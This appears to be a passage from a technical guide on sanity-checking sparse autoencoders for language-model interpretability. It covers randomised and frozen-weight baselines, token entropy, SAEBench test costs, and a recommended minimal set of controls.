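The noise control helps explain the result. In a randomised model, the word "small" still has the same embedding every time it appears, and the random layers turn that embedding into similar activations, so an SAE can easily give the word its own latent. In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector for an SAE to learn.

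Random layers can also preserve more general structure in their input. If the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sparse sum of the same features with new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in small experiments that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

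In one published example, a latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, which have little in common except the word. A learner can test whether a latent responds to a word or to an idea by writing some sentences that use the word in different senses and others that express the idea without it.

Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

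$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

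High entropy is a sign of quality only when combined with a good explanation score, since latents from the noise control also had high entropy. In Pythia-6.9B, some latents of the trained model had both, while in the randomised versions the explanations got worse as entropy rose.

Some interpretability researchers thought the result had more to do with the scoring than with SAEs. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed single-token latents, which had also inflated the scores of Anthropic's scrambled model. The commenter gave a latent that tracks position in the text as an example of what a random model wouldn't produce. Another was willing to bet that latents from random models are of much lower quality. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim that an average explanation score can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models,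 not that SAEs fail on them.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

Randomising the SAE instead of the language model tests how much the SAE's own training contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
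- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. For the frozen decoder, it shows the version the researchers recommend, in which the random directions follow the covariance of real activations.

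| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing test uses sparse probes on one or five latents. The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one name to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" succeeds on the first half of the score if the model then places Paris in Japan, and on the second half if it still gives French as the language spoken there.

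On automated interpretation, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

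Which part of the SAE a baseline freezes also matters. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder train, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these tests, and it did clearly worse. Its probing score of 0.64 is about what Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw coordinates of the residual stream at the same layer (0.65). But the fully trained SAE reached only 0.72, so the test does little to distinguish a good SAE from these baselines.

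The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly. However, a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the maximum cosine with such a feature from 0.6 to about 0.31. With the tighter limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64. These results support the researchers' case better than those at the original limit.

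They chose the soft-frozen design because an ordinary SAE's decoder directions had moved little after 5% of training, though explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suspect that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to random directions. The seed studies described earlier are evidence against this as a general explanation. If two directions each kept a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting points while moving towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that a typical latent had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in most other runs.

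Short training may explain some of the disagreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with little compute, reconstruction can look finished while decoders trained from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. A learner can check for this by saving the initial decoder and measuring how far each direction has moved by the end of training.

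On the causal editing test, an edit that changed nothing would fail the first half and pass the second, averaging about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so the test hardly distinguishes them at that layer. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline had zero explained variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

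The same paper includes a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The ranking of the architectures may depend on the training settings. Matryoshka SAEs were the worst at recovering features when Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench, although they had been the best in the benchmark's original experiments.

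### Tests that separate trained SAEs from controls

Tests with labelled concepts seem to do better than average explanation scores. In a project on predicting the outcomes of clinical trials, *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared how well single latents, random directions and neurons detected named attributes. The mean F1 score was 0.40 for latents, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But when the researchers used the same three sets to predict whether a trial would be completed, the latents were not clearly better than random directions. Their advantage was 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

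*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. It scored latents by how well they matched labelled concepts, and the scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. On an older measure, CKNNA, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

Random directions can do well because they are applied to real activations. Passages on similar topics have similar activations, so even a random direction will respond to some topics more than others, and among tens of thousands of random latents a few will track almost any common concept. For some tasks, random latents work as well as trained ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning had made to a language model, and a random dictionary with the same width and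 L0 detected them just as well (z-scores of −16.4 and −15.9). The paper tried only one random dictionary, but that was enough to show that its detection result wasn't evidence about the SAE's features.

A good score for a random control therefore shows how much of the trained SAE's score could come from the activations without any learned latents, and doesn't mean the control is broken.

### SAEBench's tests and their cost

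SAEBench combines eight kinds of test. Karvonen and colleagues timed them on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The tests need to be set up only once for several SAEs on the same model and layer.

| Test | What it measures | Minutes per SAE | Set-up minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | L0, loss recovered and related statistics | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretation | how well a judge predicts firing from a description | 9 | 0 |
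| Sparse probing | how well one or a few latents classify text | 3 | 15 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one concept's latents leaves classifiers for other concepts intact | 2 | 5 |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 6 | 22 |
| Absorption | how often other latents take over from a first-letter latent | 26 | 33 |
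| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other subjects | 10 | 33 |
| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one fact about a city or person and no others | 45 | 45 |

Running everything except RAVEL takes just under three hours for the first SAE and about an hour for each one after that. On a rented card of similar speed at $0.69 an hour, testing the first SAE would cost about $2, plus the fees for the judging model.

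The language model's ability limits these tests more than their price does. Tests that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, and Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations on the smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly. Unlearning is even harder to test, since even Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing test sets.

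For GPT-2 small, the core statistics, automated interpretation and sparse probing are probably the best choices. The probing tasks include telling programming languages apart and sorting news by topic, which a small model may be able to do. The learner can check this by first training an ordinary classifier on the full activations. If that classifier does poorly, a low score for the SAE isn't evidence that the SAE is bad.

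SAEBench scores should also be compared at a matched L0, because many of them rise or fall with sparsity. Some are unreliable even then. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested SAEs saved at many points during training and found that scores on some metrics got worse as training continued. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the tests into one score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

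### A minimum set of controls

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE under test. Each of their runs took about 12 hours on an A100, or about $25 at Runpod's late-November price. On GPT-2 small, a control costs about as much as the original 3-hour run, which is $2. Two controls are enough for a small project:

1. Train one SAE with a frozen random encoder, at the same width, L0 and number of tokens as the real one. Compare the encoder before and after training to confirm that it didn't change.
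2. Train another SAE on a copy of the language model with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled, as Anthropic did in 2023. This keeps the scale of the weights, which Pythia's untrained checkpoints don't.
3. Draw 30 live latents at random from each of the three SAEs, mix them and rate them blind, using examples from the whole activation range. If the hook point is inside an MLP, add 30 neurons.
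4. Run the same automated interpretation on all three SAEs, with some test passages that nearly fit each description. Report each latent's token entropy next to its score.
5. For each latent that the write-up discusses by name, measure specificity and sensitivity on text that played no part in choosing the label. Then ablate it, and compare the effect with that of several other directions of the same length.

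The two extra runs cost about $4. The blind rating is the slowest item on the list. At five minutes per latent, 90 latents take seven and a half hours, so a learner with less time should rate fewer latents from each SAE instead of dropping a control.
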